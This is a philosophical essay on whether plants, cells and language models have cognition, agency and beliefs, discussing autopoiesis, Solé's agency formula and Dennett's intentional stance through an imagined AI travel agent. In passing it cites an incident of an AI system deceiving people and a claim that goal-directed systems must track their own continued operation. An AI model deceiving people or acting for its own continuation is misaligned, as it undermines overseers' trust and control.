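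Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, agree that fixed responses are not cognitive but argue that plants do more than respond in fixed ways. They describe an experiment in which Dener and colleagues divided the roots of pea plants between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and one with a varying supply. When the constant supply was enough to live on, the plants grew more roots there. When it was too poor for them to survive, they grew more roots in the variable pot, where they might get enough. In another experiment, pea plants favoured soil in which nutrients were increasing, even when it was still poorer than the alternative, so they can't have been responding only to the present level.

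Adams had already considered the mallow *Lavatera cretica*, whose leaves turn at night to face the coming sunrise and keep doing so for days without following the sun. He replied that this isn't the right sort of anticipation, because real anticipation involves representing the future. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that he is confusing the behaviour with its explanation and assuming what he needs to prove. The objection is fair if flexibility is the criterion, since Adams has to bring in representations to exclude the plant. But Segundo-Ortin and Calvo concede that plants may follow fairly simple rules, such as letting a high salt concentration override gravity, and an internal clock might be enough to turn a leaf eastward every night.

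Language models are the hardest case for anyone who hopes this criterion will exclude machines, because a model can use the same stored fact about Lisbon to answer a question, correct a mistake or rearrange a trip.

### Whether it is the same learning

The dispute over plants and single cells is partly about the evidence. In *Where Association Ends*, Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments on associative learning and found more and more cases among invertebrates, but no adequate evidence in plants or in single-celled organisms, even though researchers have experimented on single-celled organisms for more than a century. A nervous system without a brain may be enough for associative learning, since experimenters have trained sea anemones, which have only a nerve net, to respond to a light that had been paired with electric shocks.

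The best-known claim that plants learn by association comes from Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016). In *Learning by Association in Plants*, they reported that pea seedlings grown in a Y-shaped maze had learned to use a neutral cue, a current of air from a fan, to find light. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment and found no such learning (*Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*). Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that his procedure was unsuitable for testing it. *Debunking a myth*, by Jon Mallatt and colleagues, cites a review of older studies, mostly from the 1960s, whose results were mixed and whose positive findings nobody had replicated. The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on associative learning in plants.

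Loy and colleagues also doubt that what researchers call learning and memory in organisms without neurons resembles what psychologists study. This broader claim is harder to defend, because slime moulds passed the tests psychologists use to recognise habituation in animals. A sceptic has to argue that different capacities can pass the same tests.

According to Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, the philosopher Carrie Figdor points out that the same mathematical model, of feedback control for instance, can fit a bacterium and an animal without showing how their behaviours are related. In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?* (2022), she proposes that scientists should identify cognitive abilities the way comparative biologists identify body parts, by their place in evolutionary history. Birds and insects both fly with wings, but their wings evolved separately, and someone who treated them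 as the same part would make bad predictions about their anatomy.

*What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?* (Figdor, 2023) distinguishes human, cybernetic and phylogenetic ways of thinking about cognition. The cybernetic sense concerns control and information, while the phylogenetic sense concerns descent. A slime mould and a dog might both have memory in the cybernetic sense without sharing a trait in the phylogenetic sense. Language models have no place in the tree of life, so anyone who asks whether they remember or plan must use the human or cybernetic sense.

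Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims reply to the sceptics by comparing cognition with "development", another word that biologists have never agreed on how to define. The biologist Ernst Mayr once called the search for shared genes in distantly related species "quite futile", but researchers later found that *Hox* genes, which help to lay out the body from front to back, exist across many animal groups. They made this discovery without first agreeing on what development was, and research on simple organisms might likewise find shared mechanisms of memory before anyone defines cognition.

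But shared genes didn't explain why a coconut crab looks so different from a star-nosed mole. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims expect the same difficulty with memory, because bacterial colonies and brains both use potassium channels but have very different kinds of memory. They also warn against assuming that all life is cognitive, since cognition would then begin with life by definition, and anything later would only be an elaboration. Their reply defends the research well but gives little support to the claim that cognition has no lower boundary.

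### A cluster of properties

In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, Buckner keeps the distinction between cognitive and non-cognitive processes but doesn't look for a single criterion. He compares cognition to metals. Metals are usually solid, shiny, dense and good at conducting electricity, and these properties occur together because of how the outer electrons of metal atoms behave. Mercury is liquid at room temperature but is still a metal. Similarly, Buckner thinks that cognitive processes share a cluster of properties because of some common mechanism, and that no property in the cluster is required.

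He takes eight properties from the tests that psychologists use on animals:

- **Sensitivity to context.** Vervet monkeys that hear an eagle alarm run out of a tree if they are in one but hide deeper if they are in bushes.
- **Speed on new problems.** Harry Harlow's monkeys needed fewer and fewer trials to learn which of two new objects hid a reward.
- **Forming classes.** Pigeons that had seen many triangles responded to new ones but sharply less to similar shapes that weren't triangles.
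- **Abstract relations.** Pigeons could tell whether a set of icons was all the same, even with icons they had never seen.
- **Combining senses.** Horses looked longer when a familiar horse walked out of sight and another horse's call came from that direction.
- **Inhibition.** An animal can drop a learned response when the rewards are reversed.
- **Ordering.** An animal that has learned to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E will choose B over D without training on that pair.
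- **Expectation.** Rooks looked longer at pictures of objects floating in the air without support.

Having one or two of the eight properties is not enough for cognition. Animals quickly learn to avoid a taste that preceded nausea, but Buckner doesn't count this as cognitive because the learning is limited to a narrow range of cues and the animal can't easily suppress it. A thermostat has none of the properties, and on the evidence so far, a slime mould has a few at most.

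Buckner's theory depends on whether the properties occur together. He cites studies of birds and mammals in which tool use, innovation, imitation and reversal learning were correlated across species. The common mechanism is less certain. One candidate is a group of brain structures that includes the hippocampus, but hippocampal size predicts only 11.5 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability. Another is a pattern of connections across the brain. Buckner admits that measures of such patterns vary continuously, which would suggest a gradual progression instead of a boundary. He leaves open whether octopuses and bees, whose brains have structures with a similar architecture, are borderline cases like mercury. Evidence about mechanisms could show whether there is a line, so his view is easier to test than most in the debate.

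A language model would pass written versions of several of Buckner's tests, but its training data probably describes them. Researchers would need to know whether the model has the abilities they test or has only learned the answers.

### Do language models only seem to have minds?

Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, examine the arguments of deflationists, who hold that it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to a language model. Some of these arguments start from the models' errors. If a student passes her own tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on everyone else's, we suspect that she memorised answers. Deflationists draw the same conclusion about a model that solves a problem but fails a slightly changed version of it.

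Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a system can have an ability and still fail to show it. Earlier models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they received the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says the boy is their son, so the surgeon is his mother. Some models wrongly gave the same answer when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died. People make similar mistakes when they say how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, without noticing that it was Noah.

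These comparisons show that isolated errors don't prove an ability is missing, but the comparisons don't prove it is there either. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less vulnerable to the altered riddle. Testing variations is still a good way to investigate a particular ability. If the travel agent can arrange a trip to Lisbon but fails when the city names change, we have reason to doubt that it was planning.

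A model can't be looking up whole conversations in the way Adams and Aizawa's example describes. If about ten words would make sense at each point in a text, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sensible texts of a hundred words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The model must therefore work out most of its replies from something more compact. This could still be a collection of shallow patterns, and only tests on new problems and studies of the model's activations can show whether it is.

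Other deflationist arguments start from how the models work or how developers trained them. The best known is that a language model only predicts the next word, or only multiplies matrices, so there is no need to suppose that it believes or reasons. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that such explanations are often compatible with explanations that cite beliefs or reasoning, just as we can explain a person's behaviour by both neurons and beliefs. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a reasoning task. "It multiplies matrices" would explain any output, so it predicts none in particular, whereas the hypothesis that a model understands other people's beliefs predicts that it will succeed at many different tasks that require this understanding.

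I think this reply succeeds against the general argument, with one exception that Grzankowski and colleagues accept. A model that has learned from many human descriptions of pain and joy can produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything, so its reports of experience are poor evidence that it is conscious. Beliefs are easier to test because they can also show in what an agent does, such as which flight it rejects.

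Some deflationists go further and say that the models' training history rules out explaining their behavior in mental terms. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what people think and want, especially when developers train it with human feedback. This is possible, but their evidence is thin. In that kind of training, a separate network usually estimates which answers people prefer, and the language model receives only its scores. This encourages the model to track people's preferences, but doesn't show that it represents their minds. Their stronger argument is that scientists still disagree about what a mind requires, including whether it requires a body.

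They conclude in favour of "modest inflationism". On a view they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a belief is an internal state that has content and plays the causal role we expect of beliefs. They argue that if a language model has such states, it has beliefs in this undemanding sense, even if human belief involves more. They are more cautious about consciousness, which many theorists think requires a high degree of integration, emotional sensitivity and self-awareness. In 2025 they thought consciousness was plausibly beyond the systems of the time.

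Grzankowski and colleagues base part of their case on how readily people attribute beliefs to language models. That is weak evidence, since people also attributed understanding to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that further evidence can overturn such attributions. A critic might also say that they have made their claim true by choosing a definition that is easy to meet. They reply that the definition picks out a real kind of mental state, but a sceptic could call the same state information processing and deny that it is mental.

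Still, not everything meets their definition of belief, which requires a state with content and a particular causal role. A thermostat's switch plausibly lacks these. Someone could therefore accept a dividing line with plants and thermostats on one side, and put a language model on the other if experiments found the required states inside it.

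## The case for tying agency to self-maintenance

Some biologists and philosophers hold that a system acts for itself only if its existence depends on what it does. A bacterium that stops swimming towards food will starve, whereas a booking program that buys the wrong ticket keeps running. On this view, a program could have internal states with content, and use them cleverly, without being an agent in its own right. "Agent" therefore has a stricter meaning in this debate than in the software industry, where it means a language model that uses tools in a loop.

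### Systems that produce themselves

The view goes back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), they argued that what all living things have in common is that they are machines that produce themselves. They called such machines autopoietic. An autopoietic machine is a network of processes that make components, and those components keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. A cell, for example, makes its own enzymes and membrane, and without them it could make nothing. A car also consists of connected processes, but its parts come from a factory. Maturana and Varela called machines like the car allopoietic, because they produce something other than themselves.

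A system maintains itself in this sense if it must act to persist. A rock lasts because strong chemical bonds hold it together, and Vakarelov remarks that it doesn't need to think, just as it doesn't need to eat or sleep. An eddy in a river constantly takes in new water, but the current and the shape of the riverbed sustain it from outside. The bonds that hold a cell together are much weaker than a rock's, so the cell lasts only as long as it keeps maintaining itself. Vakarelov thinks cognition is useful to such a system because it gains from choosing its actions well.

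Maturana and Varela did not restrict their account to any material. They held that many different components could realise the same organisation, and that any physical system organised in this way would be alive. They also denied that purpose is part of any machine, including a living one. In their view, people mention a machine's purpose to help a listener imagine the machine, so the purpose belongs to the description.

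That left later writers to explain how an organism could have goals. *OpenLife* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo and others added that what a living system does is good or bad for its own continued existence. Di Paolo described an action as an event that begins when the organism senses that things are getting worse and ends when it has reversed the trend and the response switches off.

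### When behaviour counts as action

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) developed these ideas into a definition of agency with three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because someone groups them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another, and so on without end. Adams and Aizawa used a similar regress to argue that some content must arise without an interpreter.

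Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of changes in how it interacts with its environment. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in nearly the same way, but only the diver caused the fall. The system needn't supply most of the energy. Barandiaran and colleagues count it as action when a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings.

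Normativity means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. Planets have no such standard, because they can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they serve no such standard, so they aren't actions. A kitten does have a standard, because it must stay within a certain range of temperatures, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

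Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent is a self-sustaining organisation that adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep it going. They exclude systems that only optimise "an externally fixed function". This is a fair description of how neural networks are usually trained, since developers adjust the weights to improve a score they have chosen.

Their definition doesn't exclude machines as such. They think life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because other things, such as habits, can also sustain themselves. Running every morning helps preserve the habit of running, which may fade after too many missed days. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that the need to maintain such patterns could give a system standards beyond biological survival, and that robots might be a good place to look for them.

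In the later paper *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to language models. They conclude that a model lacks individuality because its activity neither produces nor directly affects the model itself. It lacks normativity because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails the asymmetry condition because it neither starts nor sustains its exchanges with the environment. They call it "a library-that-talks", though they also think it can deeply change what people are able to do.

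The objection about asymmetry is the easiest to address through engineering. An AI travel agent that checks fares all night and buys a ticket when the price drops is no longer just waiting for questions. But acting unprompted doesn't make the program produce itself or give it a standard of its own, and Barandiaran and Almendros say language models fail both of those conditions outright.

### Viability, policy and agency

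Solé and colleagues also view agency as self-maintenance, so they rank artificial systems low on agency in their map of neural cognition. People can restart a program after a failure, and the failure rarely does it irreversible damage. A faster processor or a larger network doesn't change this, so a system's computation can increase greatly without increasing its agency.

Solé and colleagues also propose a formula for agency. It starts with viability, V(x, E), where x is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. Viability measures how far the system is from losing its organisation, for instance by running out of energy or breaking beyond repair.

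The system's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each action a in each situation, written π(a | x, E). Under some policies, the system always takes the same action in the same situation, so that action has probability 1.

The next quantity, J(π), is the total viability the system can expect if it follows that policy from now until some later time T, called the horizon:

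J(π) = 𝔼π [ ∫₀ᵀ V(x(t), E(t)) dt ]

The integral adds up viability over time. The symbol 𝔼π means the average over the possible outcomes under the policy, weighted by their probability.

Agency, 𝒜, is the size of the derivative of J with respect to the policy:

𝒜 = | ∂J / ∂π |

The derivative is the rate at which expected viability changes as the policy changes. A large value means the system's survival depends heavily on how it acts, and a value of zero means small changes in how it acts don't affect its survival.

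### A robot and a hosted model

Suppose a robot has enough charge left for 4 steps of time. It reaches its charging dock with probability p, and if it does, it stays powered for all 10 steps that we are considering. Let V be 1 while the robot has power and 0 once it has none. With separate steps in place of continuous time, the integral becomes a sum, and the expected number of powered steps is:

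J = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

Here the single number p represents the whole policy. The derivative of J with respect to p is 6, so the robot's agency is 6.

Suppose a company runs a language model on its servers for the same 10 steps, whatever the model writes. Then J = 10 under every policy, so the derivative is 0 and the model's agency is 0, even though the model may perform billions of times more computation than the robot.

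The robot would get the same score as the model if a technician recharged it whenever it stopped. J would then be 10 whether or not the robot found the dock, although its program and movements would be the same. Artificial systems therefore have low agency partly because people look after them. Engineers make backups and restart whatever crashes so that programs survive their own mistakes.

The model's score also changes if viability means staying in deployment rather than having power. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) points out that manufacturers and operators modify deployed systems that don't fulfil their purposes, and can also withdraw them. Suppose the company reviews the model after 4 steps and keeps it in service for the remaining 6 only if users liked its replies, which they do with probability q. If V is 1 while the model is deployed, then J = 4 + 6q and the model's agency is 6,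 the same as the robot's.

The model's score can rise from 0 to 6 without any change inside the model. It needn't have any information about the review, although *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a system with long-term goals must keep track of its own continued operation to fulfil them.

A defender of the formula could object that a model withdrawn from deployment hasn't lost viability, because its weights remain on a disk and the company can redeploy it. Solé and colleagues do describe the loss of viability as a loss of organisation. But the objection assumes that the system is the set of weights. If the system is instead the running program, it ends whenever the company switches it off.

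### What the score measures

Agency also depends on the horizon, T, and the scale of V. If T is 4 steps instead of 10, the robot's agency falls to 0, because its battery lasts that long whether or not it docks. Similarly, hardly anything a healthy person does affects their survival over a single second, though a great deal does over a year. If a powered robot had a viability of 100 instead of 1, its agency would be 600. Comparing a robot with a bacterium would therefore require a common scale for charge and nutrition, which the formula doesn't supply.

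Using a derivative is also a problem because it measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose an animal feeds for f hours a day and its expected viability is J = 10 − (f − 6)². Six hours is best, because feeding less leaves it hungry and feeding more exposes it to predators. The derivative is 6 at 3 hours and 0 at 6 hours, so this measure gives high agency to an animal that is slowly starving and none to one that regulates its feeding perfectly. Comparing the animal's best and worst policies would avoid the problem, but that is a different formula.

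The robot's score has the opposite fault, because it is 6 whether the robot docks every time or never. Solé and colleagues define agency in words as a capacity to maintain oneself, and a robot that never finds its dock hasn't shown that capacity. The formula measures how much a system's choices matter for its continued existence, which is how they explain it informally.

An animal can have little at stake and still want a great deal. Keepers feed a zoo lion, treat its illnesses and protect it from rivals, so its survival depends much less on its choices than a wild lion's does. Its score is low, but not zero, because it would die if it refused to eat. Yet it wants meat, and may pace before feeding time.

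Barandiaran and colleagues can account for the lion more easily because they assess agency separately for each kind of interaction. As with the kitten, an animal can have its own needs while someone else meets them. The formula combines having needs and meeting them in one number, so the lion appears to lose all its agency when the keepers provide for it.

The formula also doesn't identify a system's goal. A parent who runs into a burning house to save a child makes a choice that greatly affects their own survival, but survival isn't the aim. The robot might be heading for its dock to recharge, or because its owner wants the floor clear. Its score would be the same in both cases, so finding out which goal it has would require other tests, such as moving the charger away from where the owner wants the robot parked.

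### Whose goals they are

Defenders of the self-maintenance view can accept much of this and still argue that the hosted model has no goals of its own. They hold that a system's own goals come from what it needs to continue existing. If designers or users supply the objective, it belongs to them, even when the company will withdraw a model that fails to meet it. For this reason, Solé and colleagues call the agency of robot swarms "derived rather than intrinsic".

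Solé and colleagues also describe the homeostat, a machine built by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, as an early example of artificial agency. Whenever it left a viable range, it reconfigured itself at random until it was stable again. It regulated itself, but it didn't produce its own parts, so Maturana and Varela would call it allopoietic. It also would not have fallen apart if it had stayed outside the range.

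*AI Narrative Breakdown* makes the same argument about current AI in stronger terms. It says AI systems have no meaningful agency because their "intentions" come from outside and they behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers deliberately add. The point about determinism adds little, because Maturana and Varela thought living things were machines too, and explained them without any forces beyond those of physics. The argument therefore depends on where the intentions come from.

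Evolved goals are a good test of the claim that a goal with an outside origin can't be a system's own. Lions get hungry because ancestors that sought food left more descendants than those that didn't, so by that claim a lion's hunger isn't its own. Training a network is similar in one respect, since a process outside the network favours some dispositions over others.

A defender might answer that natural selection has no intentions, so the lion's hunger belongs to nobody else, whereas a trained model's objective belongs to its developers. Sheepdogs are a problem for this answer. Shepherds bred them to herd because herding was useful to shepherds, but a sheepdog that rounds up children in a park is doing what it wants. The breeders' purpose explains why the dog has this desire, but the desire is still the dog's own.

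Barandiaran and colleagues can give a better answer. They accept that some norms, such as social ones, come partly from outside the individual. On their account, the individual must take on these norms, act according to them, and be affected by succeeding or failing. This test concerns how the system works now, so evolved, bred and trained goals can all pass it in principle.

A deployed language model does badly on this test, because its weights usually stay the same whether its reply was good or terrible. Training, however, weakens dispositions that earn low scores and strengthens those that earn high scores, so a disposition can last because of what it leads the model to do. That is fairly close to the self-sustaining habits that Barandiaran and colleagues allow. They could reply that such a disposition still depends on a scoring system that the model does nothing to maintain, but a dog's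 trained habits may depend on its owner's treats in much the same way.

Evolved goals also don't always help an animal survive. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die. The journey is hard to explain as self-maintenance, yet the salmon seems to be pursuing a goal of its own. Defenders of the self-maintenance account could extend it to reproduction, which Lyon includes among an organism's existential goals, or to habits. Either extension weakens the link between having goals and maintaining oneself, and including habits also makes it easier for a machine to qualify as an agent.

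People also don't specify every objective that an AI system pursues. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) discusses instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help the system reach a programmed goal. It cites an incident in which an AI system deceived people as anecdotal evidence of such goals. A harmless example would be the travel agent looking for a flight from a neighbouring airport that the user never mentioned. A defender can fairly reply that this goal is still derived, since the agent would have no reason to try another airport if the user hadn't asked for a cheap ticket. This reply is weaker if the agent keeps pursuing the goal after the user has cancelled the trip.

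### Giving a machine something to lose

If agency requires self-maintenance, engineers could try to build machines that have to maintain themselves. *OpenLife* adopts the view that life-like autonomy consists in acting in ways that help one continue to exist, and applies it to agents built on language models. For example, an AI travel agent might have to pay for its own servers out of the commissions it earns, with its owner deleting it permanently if the money runs out. Its choices would then greatly affect how long it lasted, and its score on the formula would be high.

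It is less clear that staying in business would be the program's own goal. Its owner made the rule about deletion and could abolish it, whereas nobody can abolish the lion's need for food. The program also wouldn't make its own components, so it would still fail Maturana and Varela's original condition. Dodig-Crnkovic argues similarly that adaptive materials lack cognition proper because they have neither self-maintenance nor norms of their own.

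A body might not be enough to give a machine agency either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) contrasts engineered systems with bacteria and Venus flytraps, whose behaviour serves biological objectives and depends on internal states that the environment doesn't fully determine. It suggests that machines may need to learn through contact with the physical world to have this kind of agency, but adds that this contact alone may not give them an objective of their own.

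The self-supporting travel agent would at least have something to lose. But its owner could run an identical copy on free servers. With the same instructions and 300-euro limit, the copy would reject the same early flight and buy the same ticket. Anyone who says that only one of the two programs wanted the ticket must accept that the difference doesn't show in how they behaved on this trip.

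## The case for judging minds by prediction

Interpretivists judge minds by prediction, so they would give the same verdict on the travel agent program that pays for its own servers and its copy that runs on free ones. The same beliefs and desires predict what both programs will do.

The best-known version of this view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which draws on two common pictures of belief. The first treats whether someone has a belief as a fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a virus. The second treats it as depending on who is judging, like whether they have style or talent. Dennett thinks that whether someone has a belief is an objective fact, but that we can find out only by trying a particular method of prediction and seeing how well it works.

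### The intentional stance

Dennett calls this method the intentional stance and compares it with two others. Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will work as designed. We can then expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it contains gears or chips, but predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires the physical stance. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

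Observers start by assuming that the system believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from a trusted source. They also assume at first that the system is perfectly rational, and lower their expectations when it makes mistakes.

Suppose the travel agent has found that the flight leaves at 6:40 and that the first train arrives at 7:10. We would attribute both beliefs to it, along with a desire to get its user to Lisbon, and predict that it won't book that flight. We would make the same prediction even if its belief about the departure time were out of date.

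For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", where "voluminously" means in a great many situations. It believes a particular thing if that belief is part of the most predictive interpretation. In his view, being predictable in this way is all there is to believing, so successful prediction isn't evidence for some further state that is the real belief.

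Donald Davidson took a similar approach. As Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Davidson asked in 1973 how an interpreter could work out what someone believes, wants and means from their behaviour alone. The answers depend on one another. For example, if a stranger looks at a departure board and says an unfamiliar word, we can't tell whether it means "late" without assuming something about what he believes. Davidson therefore thought that interpreters must assume the people they interpret are largely rational and right about their surroundings.

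David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter can use every physical fact about the person, including facts about the brain. Chalmers proposes a computational version for AI, because researchers can examine nearly everything that happens inside a network.

### From a thermostat to a travel agent

Dennett's test requires the intentional stance to give us predictions that we didn't already have, which rules out objects such as a lectern. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But we already knew that it would stay put, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit.

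A thermostat barely passes, because anyone who understands its design can predict its behavior just as well without saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Dennett also points out that the thermostat has no concept of heat, since the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment.

A chess program passes more convincingly. Suppose a position allows 30 legal moves, but only six are any good. If we assume that the program wants to win and understands the position, our chance of guessing its move rises from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 6. Few of its opponents could predict its moves as well by studying its code.

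*AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses the example of a language-model agent organising a Valentine's Day party. Park and colleagues built agents of this kind in 2023, using GPT-3.5 to play the residents of an imaginary village. The agent has many conversations during the day, and little besides its goal of holding a party connects them or explains why the party takes shape. The travel agent's searches likewise make sense together if it wants a cheap ticket, and we can predict that it will try another airport even if we can't predict a single sentence it writes.

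*Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies interpretivism to a puzzle about names. Most of a model's words could inherit their meaning from the human texts it learned from, as the words on a photocopy inherit theirs from the original. But models can also invent names for new things. If the travel agent calls an unusual route "Magpie" and keeps using the name, the name can't have inherited its reference to that route from earlier text. It could refer to the route because the agent intends it to. On the interpretivist view, the agent has that intention if attributing it to the agent explains its behaviour well.

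The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Dennett's test depends on who is making the predictions. His example was Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. To them we would be like thermostats, so it seems we would have beliefs only from the point of view of less able observers. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers ordering 500 shares by telephone, but they might not notice that countless other movements would have affected the market in the same way. Similarly, an engineer could calculate the travel agent's every word without noticing that it would have bought the same ticket through a different website.

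### Prediction, organisation and control

Like the graded definition, interpretivism applies to systems whatever they are made of, and it allows for degrees, because beliefs and desires can predict a little of what a system does or a great deal. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online summary of Dennett's essay, suggests that AI researchers should discuss how far it makes sense to treat a system as an agent rather than whether it is one.

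The graded definition concerns how a system is organised, while interpretivists ask whether describing it in terms of beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour. A brain organoid in a dish processes signals, so it has some cognition on the graded definition. But if nothing it does can be explained by a belief or a desire, it has neither according to Dennett's interpretivism.

Levin similarly argues that the right vocabulary for a system is whichever gives an experimenter the best control over it. An engineer could make the travel agent choose a later flight by adjusting its weights, but it is much easier to tell the agent that the train is delayed. That is a reason to describe it as having beliefs about trains. Control is also a harder test than prediction, since astronomers can predict eclipses without being able to change them.

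### Cheap beliefs

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretivism attributes mental states to artificial systems too readily, and the thermostat is the obvious example. Dennett replies by imagining a better thermostat, which can detect people shivering, stores the fact that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each improvement gives its internal states more functions and makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room. Once it could work in no other setting, Dennett would say that it has beliefs about heat and about that room. His test doesn't directly examine what is inside a believer, but a system needs a complicated interior to pass it in many different situations.

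The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to different signals, and no single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. The travel agent may pass because "it multiplies matrices" is true of everything its network writes, not just its searches.

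Ned Block raised a harder objection in 1981. As Millière and Buckner (2026) recount in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, he imagined a machine that, like Adams and Aizawa's program, looks up all its replies. Using the intentional stance, we could predict the machine's replies as well as we predict a person's, but any good sense in them came from whoever filled the database.

Interpretivists can reply that nobody could build such a machine, because there are too many possible conversations to store. Any real system that passes Dennett's test must then do more than look up answers, which makes the test safer as a practical guide. But the reply doesn't defend the test as an account of what belief is, because such an account should also be right about imaginary machines. An interpretivist must either accept that Block's machine has beliefs or add a requirement about how a system produces its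 behaviour, which means giving up the claim that only prediction matters.

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, but Millière and Buckner report that the models can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that appears nowhere in the training data.

### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers uses the interpretivist test without accepting it as a theory of belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate method, as that of a system with the corresponding belief. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. An interpretivist would define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only stipulating what a new word means, so thermostats and lookup tables aren't counterexamples. He accepts that very simple systems meet his definition, and that a robot vacuum cleaner with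 a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat.

Quasi-beliefs are still useful for predicting behaviour. If a model quasi-believes that a certain answer would be most helpful, and quasi-desires to be helpful, we can expect it to give that answer. This leaves open whether the model has real beliefs, whether its states are mental at all and whether it is conscious.

The prefix "quasi-" can misleadingly suggest "fake". People have quasi-beliefs too, since we can interpret their behaviour in the same way. The claim that language models have *only* quasi-beliefs goes further and needs its own argument.

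Chalmers's stipulation avoids the objections about thermostats and lookup tables, but a system has quasi-beliefs only if some interpretation fits its behaviour. Too many interpretations may fit, or none may still fit when a user rephrases a question.

### Too many interpretations

W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson both argued that behaviour might not determine a single correct interpretation. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies their argument to AI: incompatible sets of beliefs and desires could fit the same agent equally well.

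Suppose the user will miss the early flight and lose 200 euros if the train is late, and the travel agent will pay up to 40 euros extra for a later flight. One interpreter says the agent believes there is a 20 per cent chance of a late train, because 20 per cent of 200 is 40. Another says the agent believes the chance is 10 per cent but cares twice as much about each euro when the train is late (and eight-ninths as much when it is on time).

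Offering the agent insurance wouldn't show who is right. If it thinks the chance is 20 per cent, it should pay up to 20 euros for a policy that pays 100 euros if the train is late. If it thinks the chance is 10 per cent, it should also pay up to 20 euros, because it values the money twice as much in that case. The same is true of every other bet on the train. What matters for the agent's choices is probability multiplied by value, and the two interpretations always give the same result:

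- **Late train:** 0.2 × 1 = 0.1 × 2
- **Train on time:** 0.8 × 1 = 0.9 × 8/9

Dennett accepts that two interpretations might be about equally good and better than any others. He says that this would be an objective fact about the system, and that the problem is negligible in practice for people. An interpreter could also reject the 10 per cent interpretation because the agent has no reason to care more about money when a train is late. In Dennett's method, observers attribute to a system the desires it ought to have. This is fairly easy with people, who nearly all want food, comfort and survival, but it is less obvious what a language model ought to want.

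Lewis's version of interpretation would allow researchers to look inside the agent, so they would no longer be relying on behaviour alone. If they found an internal estimate of 20 per cent, and changing it changed what the agent was willing to pay, they would have a good reason to prefer the first interpretation.

What Chalmers calls thought logging would keep a running record of an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. If several sets of attitudes fit equally well, the record will partly reflect the choices of whoever designed the logging system. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* concludes that researchers must either abandon interpretivism or justify stricter rules for choosing between interpretations.

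### Answers that change with the question

Language models sometimes change their answers when a user rephrases the question, which makes it hard to say what they believe. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that models represent the world internally, but are less sure that the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They describe the behaviour of models in games as suggestive but not decisive.

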